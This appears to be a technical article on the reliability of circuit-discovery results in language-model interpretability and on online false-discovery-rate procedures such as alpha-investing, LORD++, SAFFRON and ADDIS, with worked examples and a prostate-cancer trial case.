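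The search settings mattered more. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed how the search combines scores across prompts and which activations it substitutes. The two versions returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges. One circuit's output differed from the model's on 19% of prompts and the other's on 20%, so this measure gives almost no reason to prefer either. For the IOI task, two settings produced circuits that shared one edge, but both circuits' outputs differed from the model's on 69% of prompts, which is better evidence that the search failed than that the model has rival mechanisms.

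Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small across a grid that crossed seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed that selected them. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statement gave the part of the model where the circuit mainly lies and how widely it spreads.

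Of 15,840 combinations of the seven analytic choices, 7,561 yielded a circuit that satisfied the threshold rule. Two of these combinations picked at random led to different conclusions 73% of the time. The most common conclusion, from 41% of successful combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. When the metric, the most influential choice, was standardised, 59% of pairs still disagreed.

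Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the disagreement fell to 27%. That average is lowered by 2,692 circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which all led to the same statement. Among circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, the disagreement ranged from 34% to 58% depending on size. Random circuits of matched size disagreed 42% of the time overall, compared with 27% for the discovered ones, so the searches pick up real structure. But a reader who knows only one published analysis has little assurance that another competent analyst would locate the behaviour in the same part of the model.

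### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues this using 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the paper's main task, a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must copy the word that came next. Some prompts contained only rare words and others only common ones. Within each model, circuits from different frequency groups had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 to 0.76.

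Edges found only in the circuits for rare words helped almost as much with common words, which is evidence against those circuits containing machinery specific to rare words. In the four larger models, edges unique to one group gave other groups 93% to 97% of the improvement they gave their own. The same number of random edges improved accuracy very little. Edges that the search selected for at least three of the five groups (one of which was a mixed control) recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in those models. When a second search in the same group returned a different circuit, each circuit performed about as well on the other's test prompts as on its own.

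To check that the tests could detect a difference, the study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of them, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests correctly found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed about as often as they would by chance. They agreed on whether an example came out right 78% to 93% of the time. Their average accuracy on their own group was between 88% and 96%, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and ranges from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The IOI circuits scored 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

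That conclusion is also too strong. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. Circuits with random answers will agree only by chance, which shows that they don't work, rather than that they use different mechanisms. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and still had a kappa below 0.05, so their few errors fell on different prompts. A shared mechanism with some noise from the ablation could also produce that pattern.

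The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly kept the search method fixed and changed the prompts, whereas Mahale also changed the method. In Mahale's grid, fixing the seed that selected the prompts reduced disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points. New prompts seem to change which edges a search picks but affect the conclusion less than a new metric or ablation method can.

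Better search methods might reduce the disagreement. In the four larger Pythia models, circuits from EAP-IG, a refined version of EAP, kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the effect, kept 79% to 99%. Mahale relied on the EAP family, as did Méloux and colleagues, so some of the instability they found may come from poor searches. Méloux and colleagues reply that an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt even when it is measured exactly, and that every method has to average these effects and choose a cutoff.

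### False discoveries when several circuits pass

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

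This problem is called non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data would not single out one explanation. The counts probably overstate the disagreement, since adding a superfluous neuron to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, and nobody can run such a count on a large language model. Still, preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

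*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting either node to zero leaves the output correct, because the other node still carries the input. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful, and the first two are equally small.

An FDR calculation requires every null hypothesis to be either true or false, and the wording of the claim can determine which. Suppose node A reproduces the output when node B is zero, and B does the same when A is zero. If a registry records those two claims as discoveries, both are true. If it instead records "A is the only node that can produce the output" and the same claim about B, both are false. The experiments are the same in both cases, but the false discovery proportion is 0% under the first wording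 and 100% under the second.

"False discovery" is well defined if the claim states its interventions, score and threshold. A claim such as "this is the circuit for IOI" also requires someone to specify what would make another circuit a competitor. The claims that He and colleagues certified avoid this problem, because "some set of three heads suffices and no smaller set does" can be true no matter how many such sets exist.

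Another experiment can sometimes decide between candidates. Forcing A to be 1 while the input is 0 makes the example network output 1. The circuit {B} predicts 0, so it fails. Forcing B to be 1 eliminates {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that any of them may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the model.

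### Random networks as a control

In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for multiple comparisons, found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotional content. The equivalent test for a language model is to run the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the analysis finds a convincing mechanism there too, it is unreliable.

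*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this check into a test:

1. Run the full analysis on the trained network and record a score, such as the faithfulness of the circuit it finds.
2. Give B copies of the network random weights and repeat the full analysis on each.
3. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The added 1 keeps the p-value valid for any B. Unlike Shi and colleagues' comparison of a finished circuit with random circuits, this test reruns the search on every random network, so it accounts for how well the search can do by chance. It can account for analytic flexibility in the same way. If an analyst tries ten analyses on the trained network and keeps the best score, and does exactly the same on each random network, the p-value does not need to be multiplied by ten.

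The published demonstrations concern probes rather than circuits. A probe is a simple classifier used to read some property off a network's activations. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information the probes read was already present in the words themselves and survived a pass through random layers.

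A fully random network is an easy baseline for a circuit to beat, as the paper says of such tests in general. A random GPT-2 Small cannot do the IOI task, so a circuit that beats it may show only that training had some effect. A stricter baseline is the trained network with a single block randomised, or a copy from partway through training.

Small p-values also take a lot of compute. A test level of 0.0005 requires at least 1,999 random networks. Extracting the 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or roughly ten hours each. At that rate, testing one claim at that level would take about 20,000 GPU hours.

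### Fixing or declaring the analysis

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before running the experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for it in behavioural studies of language models. To show why it is needed, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. The effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative, depending on the version. Circuit studies are also easy to rerun and involve many defensible choices, the two features that Vaccaro blames.

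Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model versions, full prompts, main outcome, statistical test and rule for interpreting it. They also report the history of pilot runs, so a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one has to disclose this. For circuits, they would also need to specify in advance the ablation method, the reference circuits and whether the evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

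Mahale's study shows that preregistration is practical. Mahale fixed the decision thresholds on 6 August 2026, wrote an abstract in advance for each of the two possible outcomes, and dated the finished paper 12 August. The study also shows that a preregistered plan can still contain the wrong analysis. The planned comparison with random circuits pooled all sizes, and the random circuits looked more stable than the discovered ones. When circuits of equal size were compared, the discovered ones looked more stable. Mahale reported both results.

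The alternative is to declare a set of analyses and run them all. If the claim is that the circuit passes at least one of ten analyses, the valid p-value is ten times the smallest. If the claim is that it passes all ten, the valid p-value is the largest, with no correction. When this stronger claim is false, at least one analysis has a true null hypothesis, and the largest p-value can be small only if the p-value from that analysis is small too. If the ten p-values range from 0.0004 to 0.03, the first claim has a p-value of 0.004 and the second has 0.03. An online procedure can use either, as long as the researcher chooses which one beforehand.

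Mahale proposes a different rule, which accepts a claim if a large enough share of the declared analyses agree on it. The loosest version requires 80% agreement, and the most common IOI statement reached 41%. This share is not a p-value, because the analyses are a designed list rather than a random sample, so an online procedure cannot use it directly. However, a minimum share could be required before a claim is tested. A researcher could still meet that requirement by declaring a narrow list of analyses, although Mahale requires a citation for every option.

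*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit's structure stays the same under limited changes to the dataset used to find it. This addresses the instability under resampling that Méloux and colleagues measured. The guarantee does not cover changes of metric, which affected Mahale's statements far more than new prompts did.

Preregistration is harder to enforce for circuits than for clinical trials. A trial's data do not exist when the investigators register it, but anyone can download GPT-2 Small, run the analysis privately and register it the next day. Generating the test prompts from a random seed that becomes public only after registration would prevent researchers from selecting prompts that happen to favour the circuit, but they could still find out beforehand which ablation method favours it.

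## Alpha-wealth: an error budget that grows with discoveries

Researchers who fix their analyses in advance and obtain a valid p-value for each circuit claim must still choose the level of each test. The simplest safe method is alpha-spending, in which the levels add up to no more than α, the error rate the researchers will tolerate (0.05 in what follows). The halving levels described earlier are an example. A test of a true null hypothesis produces a false discovery with probability at most its level, so the expected number of false discoveries in the whole stream is at most 0.05. The probability of making at least one cannot exceed that expected number, so alpha-spending controls the FWER however the tests depend on one another.

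### How alpha-spending runs out

Shi and colleagues test sufficiency by checking whether a circuit is more faithful than 90% of random ones. With 100 random circuits, the smallest possible p-value is 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 0.000027. If a researcher spends half the remaining budget on each test, the eleventh test's level is 0.000024, which is below that minimum. From the eleventh test onwards, even a circuit that beat all 100 random circuits could not pass.

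Drawing more random circuits solves the resolution problem, since with 200 of them the smallest possible p-value is less than one in a billion. But the significance level for the eleventh claim is still 0.000024, and a candidate has to beat at least 196 of the 200 to reach it. A circuit that is truly more faithful than 95% of random circuits would pass about 70% of the time as the first claim in the stream but less than 3% of the time as the eleventh. To keep that chance from falling, researchers would have to draw more random circuits for each new claim than for the one before.

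A slower schedule only postpones the problem, because any infinite list of levels with a finite sum must shrink towards zero. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2017) uses levels that shrink a little faster than 1/t. With a total of 0.05, these levels stay above the 100-circuit limit until about the 79th claim, but the first claim gets a level of only 0.0027. When Robertson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests with this schedule, alpha-spending found fewer than 20% of the true effects, whether these made up 1% of the hypotheses or 90%.

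### Alpha-investing

Cook, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, credit the statistician John Tukey with the idea of a stock of alpha-wealth that tests use up. Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, allowed the stock to grow again. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Start with wealth W(0) = αη, where η is a positive constant, usually 1 − α. For α = 0.05 this gives 0.0475.
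2. Before the t-th test, choose a level α_t using only the record of earlier decisions. The charge α_t/(1 − α_t) must not exceed the current wealth.
3. If the test does not reject its null hypothesis, subtract that charge.
4. If it does reject, subtract nothing and add a reward of at most α. Most users take the full α.

A discovery can increase the error budget for further tests because the target is now a proportion. If 5% of discoveries may be false, then 20 discoveries leave room for one false one, so each discovery adds a reward of 0.05 to the budget. Under FWER control, a discovery adds no reward, because a single false discovery is a failure however many true ones accompany it.

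The charge, α_t/(1 − α_t), is slightly larger than the level α_t because only tests that make no discovery are charged. A test of a true null hypothesis makes a false discovery, and so isn't charged, with probability α_t. Its expected charge is therefore (1 − α_t) × α_t/(1 − α_t) = α_t, which is also its expected number of false discoveries.

### A ledger of six circuit tests

Foster and Stine's procedure lets the researcher choose the level of each test. Suppose a researcher always chooses the level at which a test that yields no discovery halves the current wealth, and tests six circuits against 100 random circuits each.

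| Test | Wealth before | Level | Random circuits beaten | p-value | Discovery | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0232 | 93 | 0.206 | no | 0.0238 |
| 2 | 0.0238 | 0.0117 | 97 | 0.0078 | yes | 0.0738 |
| 3 | 0.0738 | 0.0356 | 96 | 0.0237 | yes | 0.1238 |
| 4 | 0.1238 | 0.0583 | 94 | 0.117 | no | 0.0619 |
| 5 | 0.0619 | 0.0300 | 95 | 0.0576 | no | 0.0309 |
| 6 | 0.0309 | 0.0152 | 98 | 0.0019 | yes | 0.0809 |

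The researcher makes three discoveries. Alpha-spending by halves would have accepted only the second circuit, because its levels for the third and sixth tests are 0.0063 and 0.0008.

The third circuit counted as a discovery partly because of when it was tested. Its p-value of 0.0237 would have narrowly missed the opening level of 0.0232. By the fourth test, two discoveries had raised the level to 0.0583, above the conventional 0.05. A circuit that beat 95 random circuits would have counted as a discovery on that test, although it would fail an ordinary uncorrected test. The fifth circuit did beat 95, but it was tested one place too late to count.

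### Price, level and payout

Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, separated three quantities that Foster and Stine had tied together. They wanted a rule flexible enough for, among other things, public databases that charge users for tests. For each test the researcher chooses a price φ_t, a level α_t and a payout ψ_t. The researcher pays the price whatever the result and receives the payout only for a discovery:

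W(t) = W(t − 1) − φ_t + R_t ψ_t

where R_t is 1 for a discovery and 0 otherwise. Wealth starts at αη as before and may never become negative. The payout has a cap:

ψ_t ≤ min(φ_t/ρ_t + α, φ_t/α_t + α − 1)

Here ρ_t is the test's highest possible probability of rejecting its null hypothesis when the null is false. In the sufficiency test, ρ_t is 1 as long as the level is at least the smallest possible p-value, because a circuit that beats every random circuit is then certain to pass.

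For a price of 0.02 and ρ_t = 1, the choices are:

- A level of 0.0196 allows a payout of 0.07, which returns the price and adds 0.05. This is Foster and Stine's original rule.
- A level of 0.0200, equal to the price, allows a payout of 0.05.
- A level of 0.0211 allows no payout at all. This is alpha-spending.

The researcher therefore gains the whole reward by accepting a level about 7% lower than under alpha-spending. Lowering the level below 0.0196 does not increase the reward, because the first part of the cap limits it to 0.07.

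If ρ_t is below 1, a different combination of level and payout is better. For example, when even the largest plausible effect would pass only half the time (ρ_t = 0.5), a level of 0.0192 allows a payout of 0.09. Aharoni and Rosset recommend the level at which the two parts of the cap are equal, and prove that it maximises the expected payout under certain conditions. With ρ_t = 1 their version is the same as Foster and Stine's, so it offers no advantage for the sufficiency test.

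Aharoni and Rosset simulated 200 independent tests, in which about 20 null hypotheses were false, and deducted a tenth of the current alpha-wealth for each test. On average, alpha-spending made 0.58 true discoveries, alpha-investing 0.89 and the optimised version 0.93. The false discoveries averaged 0.05, 0.09 and 0.10. Rewarding discoveries increased the number of true discoveries by more than half compared with alpha-spending, but every method still missed over 95% of the real effects. They describe both the effect size and the share of false null hypotheses here as quite large, and every method made fewer discoveries in harder settings.

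### Why the error rate stays bounded

The proof follows a single quantity through the stream. Let R be the number of discoveries so far, V the number of false ones and W the current wealth, and define

A = αR − V + αη − W

Before any test, R and V are zero and W is αη, so A starts at zero. Aharoni and Rosset show that A is a submartingale, meaning that, given the decisions so far, its expected value after the next test is at least its current value.

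If the null hypothesis is true, any rejection is a false discovery, and the test changes A by φ_t − (1 − α + ψ_t)R_t. A rejection happens with probability at most α_t, so the expected change is at least φ_t − (1 − α + ψ_t)α_t, which is nonnegative as long as ψ_t ≤ φ_t/α_t + α − 1.

If the null hypothesis is false, the test cannot add a false discovery, and A changes by φ_t − (ψ_t − α)R_t. The probability of a rejection is now at most ρ_t, so the expected change is not negative as long as ψ_t ≤ φ_t/ρ_t + α. The two parts of the cap on the payout are the conditions for these two cases.

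The expected value of A therefore never falls below zero. Since W is never negative, αR − V + αη is at least as large as A, and its expected value cannot be negative either. Rearranging gives

mFDR = E[V] / (E[R] + η) ≤ α

where E stands for the expected value. This ratio is the marginal false discovery rate, and it is what alpha-investing controls. Foster and Stine show that the bound also holds at the moment of each discovery, so a researcher cannot escape it by reporting results just after a success.

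The argument requires two bounds to hold whatever the earlier decisions were. Given those decisions, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis must be at most α_t. Statisticians call p-values with this property conditionally super-uniform. The probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis must be at most ρ_t, which always holds when ρ_t is 1. The argument does not require the tests to be independent.

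Testing two circuits against the same 100 random circuits could violate the condition. If the random circuits happen to be unusually poor, both candidates look good, so a false discovery on the second is more likely after a discovery on the first. The history in the condition also includes only whether each earlier test produced a discovery, not how close the result came. The condition therefore doesn't cover a researcher who raises the next significance level because the last circuit narrowly missed.

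### How the marginal rate differs from the FDR

The FDR is the average of a proportion, while the mFDR is a ratio of two averages. If a research field were rerun many times, it might make one discovery, which is false, in half of the reruns and 99 discoveries, all true, in the other half. The false discovery proportion would be 100% in the first half and zero in the second, so the FDR would be 50%. The expected number of false discoveries would be 0.5 and the expected number of discoveries would be 50, so the mFDR would be at most 1%. The mFDR is low because the productive reruns contribute most of the discoveries, but that doesn't help readers whose field turns out like one of the unproductive reruns.

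Javanmard and Montanari produced a gap between the mFDR and the FDR in a simulation of 3,000 tests at one fixed threshold. The 300 real effects had strongly correlated measurements, so they tended to pass or fail together. The mFDR was below 0.2, and the FDR was about 0.6 or higher.

The constant η also makes the bound more lenient when discoveries are few. If a stream yields three discoveries on average, the bound allows an average of 0.05 × 3.95 ≈ 0.2 false ones, or 6.6% of three. If every null hypothesis in the stream is true, all discoveries are false, so setting η = 1 − α gives E[V] ≤ α(E[V] + 1 − α), which simplifies to E[V] ≤ α. The probability of any false discovery is then at most α as well.

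Javanmard and Montanari later proved that rules of this kind can control the FDR itself, under stricter conditions. The p-values of true null hypotheses must be independent of one another and of all the other p-values, and the rule must be monotone, which means that an extra earlier discovery never lowers a later test level. The FDR is then at most the starting wealth plus the constant that replaces α in the payout cap. The rule in the ledger is monotone, so under independence its FDR is at most 0.0475 + 0.05, or 9.75%.

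To guarantee an FDR of 5%, the researcher could set both amounts to 0.025. The second circuit would then be tested at a level of 0.0062, which is below its p-value of 0.0078, and none of the six circuits would be a discovery. The choice of guarantee matters less in long streams. In simulations with 3,000 independent tests, Javanmard and Montanari found that controlling the mFDR instead of the FDR increased power only marginally. LORD++, a later rule, further reduces the loss of power by adding the full α to the wealth for every discovery after the first.

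Even the FDR is only an average. In another of their simulations, with 1,000 tests of which 100 had real effects, alpha-investing kept the FDR below 5%, yet in 13% of the runs more than 15% of the discoveries were false.

### When the budget grows and when it dies

Cook and colleagues describe each test as a game against nature in which the stake is alpha-wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected change in wealth is −φ_t + α_t ψ_t. If it is false, the expected change is −φ_t + ρ_t ψ_t, where ρ_t is now the actual power. Skipping the test leaves wealth unchanged. Under Foster and Stine's rule, a stake φ_t of 0.01 gives a level α_t of 0.0099 and a reward ψ_t of 0.06. Testing a false claim then loses 0.0094 on average, and testing a true one with power 0.8 gains 0.038. The expected change is therefore positive if the claim has at least a 20% chance of being true. A circuit that someone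 has studied for months may meet that threshold, but the average output of an automated search may not.

By the same arithmetic, a constant level of about 0.0018 would make the rewards just balance the charges in the earlier example of a thousand claims, 100 of them true. At that level, the tests would find about a third of the true claims, nearly the same as the 33 that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found with all the p-values in hand. The results are close because both methods let the number of discoveries determine how much error the tests may use. But the online researcher could run out of wealth before making the first discovery. The starting wealth covers only 26 failures in a row at this level, and there is a 39% chance that the first 26 tests find nothing.

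*Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026) lists budget exhaustion, or alpha-death, among the well-documented problems of alpha-investing. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes the same tightening favorably, as an automatic brake when discoveries are scarce. For circuit tests, the tightening can become permanent. Under the rule in the ledger, ten failures at the start would bring the eleventh level to 0.000023, again below the smallest p-value that 100 random circuits can give. No later test could then succeed and restore the wealth unless the researcher drew more random circuits.

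*Tacet* (Abuah, 2026) shows how much the order of tests can matter. It applies a variant that stakes half the remaining wealth on each claim to SWE-bench Verified, a public leaderboard on which 134 AI systems had tried to fix real software faults. The ranking implies 8,911 claims that one system is better than another. When the claims were tested in reading order, the procedure supported none of them, because the leaderboard begins with nearly tied systems and those comparisons used up the budget before the clear differences came up. When the claims were tested from the strongest evidence to the weakest, it supported 6,545. Staking anything from 10% to 90% of the wealth gave the same two counts.

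The second count is not a legitimate result, because researchers may not use the p-values to choose the order of the tests. They may use independent information, however. Javanmard and Montanari simulated an investigator who had a separate, noisy measurement of each effect and tested the most promising hypotheses first. When real effects were rare, this ordering raised power by as much as 20% to 30% under a rule from the same family. Circuit researchers could similarly rank their candidates on one set of prompts, then test them on fresh prompts against freshly drawn random circuits.

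A run of easy successes creates the opposite danger. The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* each beat 100 out of 100 random sets of edges. If a researcher had entered them in the ledger one after another, the wealth would have reached 3.8 and the next level 0.65. A 76th circuit that beat only 90 of 100 random circuits, with a p-value of 0.58, would then have counted as a discovery. The mFDR bound permits this, since 5% of 75 discoveries allows almost four false ones. But a reader interested in the 76th circuit would learn practically nothing from the fact that it passed.

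Cook and colleagues call this piggybacking, and note that it can happen by luck as well as by design. In one of their simulated streams, almost all of the first 100 null hypotheses were false and almost all of the next 100 were true. Aharoni and Rosset's optimised rule made eight false discoveries after the change, while Cook and colleagues' own rule made none. Their rule uses the prior probability that the null hypothesis is true to set how much alpha-wealth each test uses, so a doubtful claim has the same prospects early and late in the stream. To apply it to circuits, someone would have to supply that probability for every claim.

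## LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS: how they set test levels and what power they have

Alpha-investing lets the researcher choose the level of each test. The later procedures LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS compute every level by formula, using an idea that Ramdas and colleagues proposed in 2017. They estimate the false discovery proportion from the levels used so far and never choose a level that would push the estimate above α.

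### An estimate of the false discovery proportion

As with alpha-spending, the levels of the true nulls tested so far add up, on average, to at least the number of false discoveries. With R discoveries in the first t tests, this suggests the estimate

FDP*(t) = (sum of the levels α_j over the true nulls among the first t tests) / max(R, 1)

Nobody can calculate this, because nobody knows which nulls are true. The three procedures replace the numerator with a sum over all tests and differ in what each test adds to it.

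| Procedure | What the j-th test adds | Usual cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| LORD++ | α_j, whatever the p-value | none |
| SAFFRON | α_j/(1 − λ) if the p-value is above λ, otherwise nothing | λ = 0.5 |
| ADDIS | α_j/(τ − λ) if the p-value is above λ but not above τ, otherwise nothing | λ = 0.25, τ = 0.5 |

A rule that keeps the estimate at or below α controls the mFDR if the p-values are conditionally super-uniform, though ADDIS needs a stronger condition. It also controls the FDR if, in addition, the p-values meet the independence condition given earlier and the rule is monotone. Correlated tests can break the FDR guarantee. In simulations in *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), SAFFRON's FDR rose well above its target when the tests were correlated.

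### LORD++

LORD stands for "levels based on recent discovery". Javanmard and Montanari devised the original, and Ramdas and colleagues improved it to LORD++, whose level for test t is

α_t = W0 × γ(t) + (α − W0) × γ(t − d1) + α × [γ(t − d2) + γ(t − d3) + …]

Here W0 is the starting wealth, and d1, d2 and so on are the positions of successive discoveries in the stream. The γ values are a fixed list of shrinking fractions that add up to at most one. The first term is test t's share of the starting wealth. LORD++ spreads the reward from each discovery over the tests that follow, starting again from the first γ value.

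Ramdas and colleagues suggest W0 = α/2 and

γ(j) = 0.0722 × log(max(j, 2)) / (j × e^√(log j))

The list starts 0.050, 0.011, 0.009. With α = 0.05 and discoveries on the second and fourth tests, the levels are as follows.

| Test | From the starting wealth | From the first discovery | From the second discovery | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | | | 0.00125 |
| 2 (discovery) | 0.00027 | | | 0.00027 |
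| 3 | 0.00023 | 0.00125 | | 0.00148 |
| 4 (discovery) | 0.00019 | 0.00027 | | 0.00046 |
| 5 | 0.00016 | 0.00023 | 0.00250 | 0.00290 |
| 6 | 0.00014 | 0.00019 | 0.00054 | 0.00088 |

The first discovery adds 0.025 to the wealth and the second adds 0.05. They differ because the denominator of the estimate, max(R, 1), is 1 both before and after the first discovery and doesn't rise until the second. The starting wealth and the first reward must therefore total at most α, while each later discovery adds a full α.

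After six tests the levels add up to 0.0072. Dividing by the two discoveries gives an estimated false discovery proportion of 0.0036, far below the permitted 0.05, because LORD++ reserves most of its budget for later tests. The first ten tests receive about a tenth of the starting wealth, and the first thousand receive less than a third. None of the six circuits in the earlier ledger would have been a discovery under LORD++. The smallest p-value there, 0.0019, came on the sixth test, when the level would have been 0.00014.

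### SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD++ adds every test's level to its estimate of false discoveries as if every null were true, which is too conservative when many nulls are false. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates the total level used on true nulls. It adds twice a test's level if the p-value is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If a null is true and its p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the p-value exceeds 0.5 half the time, so the amount added is right on average. A real effect seldom gives a p-value above 0.5, so it usually adds nothing to the estimate.

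If the thousand claims, of which 100 are true, are all tested at the same level, LORD++ counts all 1,000 as true nulls. If the 900 false claims have evenly spread p-values, about 450 of them exceed 0.5, and SAFFRON doubles that number to count about 900 true nulls. The difference is small here, but if half the claims were true, SAFFRON would count about 500 and LORD++ still 1,000.

SAFFRON sets its levels with the LORD++ formula, but it multiplies everything by 1 − λ and moves down the list of γ values only after a p-value above λ. It also caps the level at λ. Alpha-investing is the special case in which λ equals the test level, so only tests that don't reject the null hypothesis use up any of the error budget.

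The estimate is too high when the false claims are far from true. Suppose the null is that a circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits, and it is actually more faithful than only half of them. It will beat about 50 of 100 sampled random circuits, and its p-value will be almost 1. Statisticians call such a null conservative, because small p-values are even rarer than validity requires. If all 900 false claims were like this, SAFFRON would estimate 1,800 true nulls, twice the real number, although hardly any of the 900 could produce a false discovery.

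*ADDIS* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) corrects this by discarding p-values above 0.5, as if nobody had run those tests, and in effect doubling the others to allow for the selection. This changes little when the p-values are evenly spread. About 225 of the 900 then fall between 0.25 and 0.5, and ADDIS counts each of them four times against the false discovery limit, which gives 900 again. When all 900 lie near 1, it counts none. In the paper's simulations, SAFFRON sometimes had less power than LORD++ when the nulls were conservative. ADDIS had more power than either in that case, and lost almost none when the nulls were not conservative.

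Automated circuit searches probably produce many candidates that fail by a wide margin, so ADDIS seems well suited to them. Its stronger condition is that when a true null's p-value falls below τ, dividing it by τ must still give a valid p-value. With 100 random circuits, no p-value can fall between 0.451 and 0.583, so the condition fails slightly at τ = 0.5. Setting τ to 0.451 satisfies it.

### Power in a stream of 1,000 tests

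Robertson and colleagues compared the procedures on 1,000 independent tests of whether a mean is above zero. Real effects had means around 3, in units of the measurement's standard deviation, and true nulls had means around −0.5. They varied the share of real effects from 0.01 to 0.9 and ran each setting 10,000 times.

Testing every hypothesis at 0.05 gave an FDR of 0.65 when 1% of the effects were real, with about 16 false discoveries and eight true ones. The nulls were conservative, so this FDR was lower than it could have been. If their means had been exactly zero, about 50 true nulls would have been rejected, for an FDR of about 0.86. The uncorrected FDR stayed above 0.05 until roughly 30% of the effects were real. All the other procedures kept the FDR below 0.05 throughout.

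Except when real effects were very rare, LORD++ found far more of them than alpha-spending, whose power stayed below 0.2. LORD++ always found fewer than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. SAFFRON found more than LORD++ once over 5% of the effects were real, and more than Benjamini-Hochberg once over 50% were. ADDIS found more than Benjamini-Hochberg once 20% were real, and more than SAFFRON except when nearly all were.

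Both adaptive procedures found more real effects than uncorrected testing did when the share of real effects was high enough, above 70% for SAFFRON and above 60% for ADDIS. This is possible because, with 70% real effects, testing at a constant level of 0.05 produces an FDR below 3%, so a target of 5% allows levels above 0.05. If a tenth of circuit claims are true, as in the running example, ADDIS would be the most powerful of the three, provided that the stream is this long and the tests are independent.

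### Seven treatments for prostate cancer

The STAMPEDE trial compares treatments for advanced prostate cancer with standard hormone therapy and adds new treatments over time. Robertson and colleagues applied the procedures to its first seven comparisons, with α = 0.05 and an assumed maximum of 20 treatments. With a known maximum, a procedure can divide its whole budget among that many tests instead of reserving some for an unlimited number of later ones.

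| Treatment added to standard care | p-value | Procedures that made a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Zoledronic acid | 0.450 | none |
| Docetaxel | 0.006 | uncorrected, Benjamini-Hochberg, SAFFRON |
| Zoledronic acid and docetaxel | 0.022 | uncorrected |
| Celecoxib | 0.847 | none |
| Zoledronic acid and celecoxib | 0.130 | none |
| Abiraterone | 0.001 | all except LORD++ |
| Radiotherapy | 0.266 | none |

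LORD++ made no discoveries. It would have tested an eighth treatment at a level of 0.0002, compared with 0.0025 for Bonferroni and 0.0165 for SAFFRON. This is partly due to its settings. A level of 0.0002 implies a starting wealth of about 0.005, the value Javanmard and Montanari used in their simulations. With a starting wealth of 0.025, LORD++ would have tested abiraterone at a little above 0.001 and counted it as a discovery.

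SAFFRON's success with docetaxel was just as narrow. Its default settings give the second test a level of 0.0062, barely above docetaxel's p-value of 0.006. The level was that high only because the first treatment's p-value, 0.45, was below λ and so used none of the error budget.

The review by Robertson and colleagues describes anything under 1,000 tests as challenging for online procedures. In *Online error control for platform trials*, Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2022) simulated trials with 5 to 20 treatments. When only one treatment worked and it came late or at a random point, LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS all found it less often than Bonferroni did. When seven of 15 treatments worked and came in random order, all three did better than Bonferroni.

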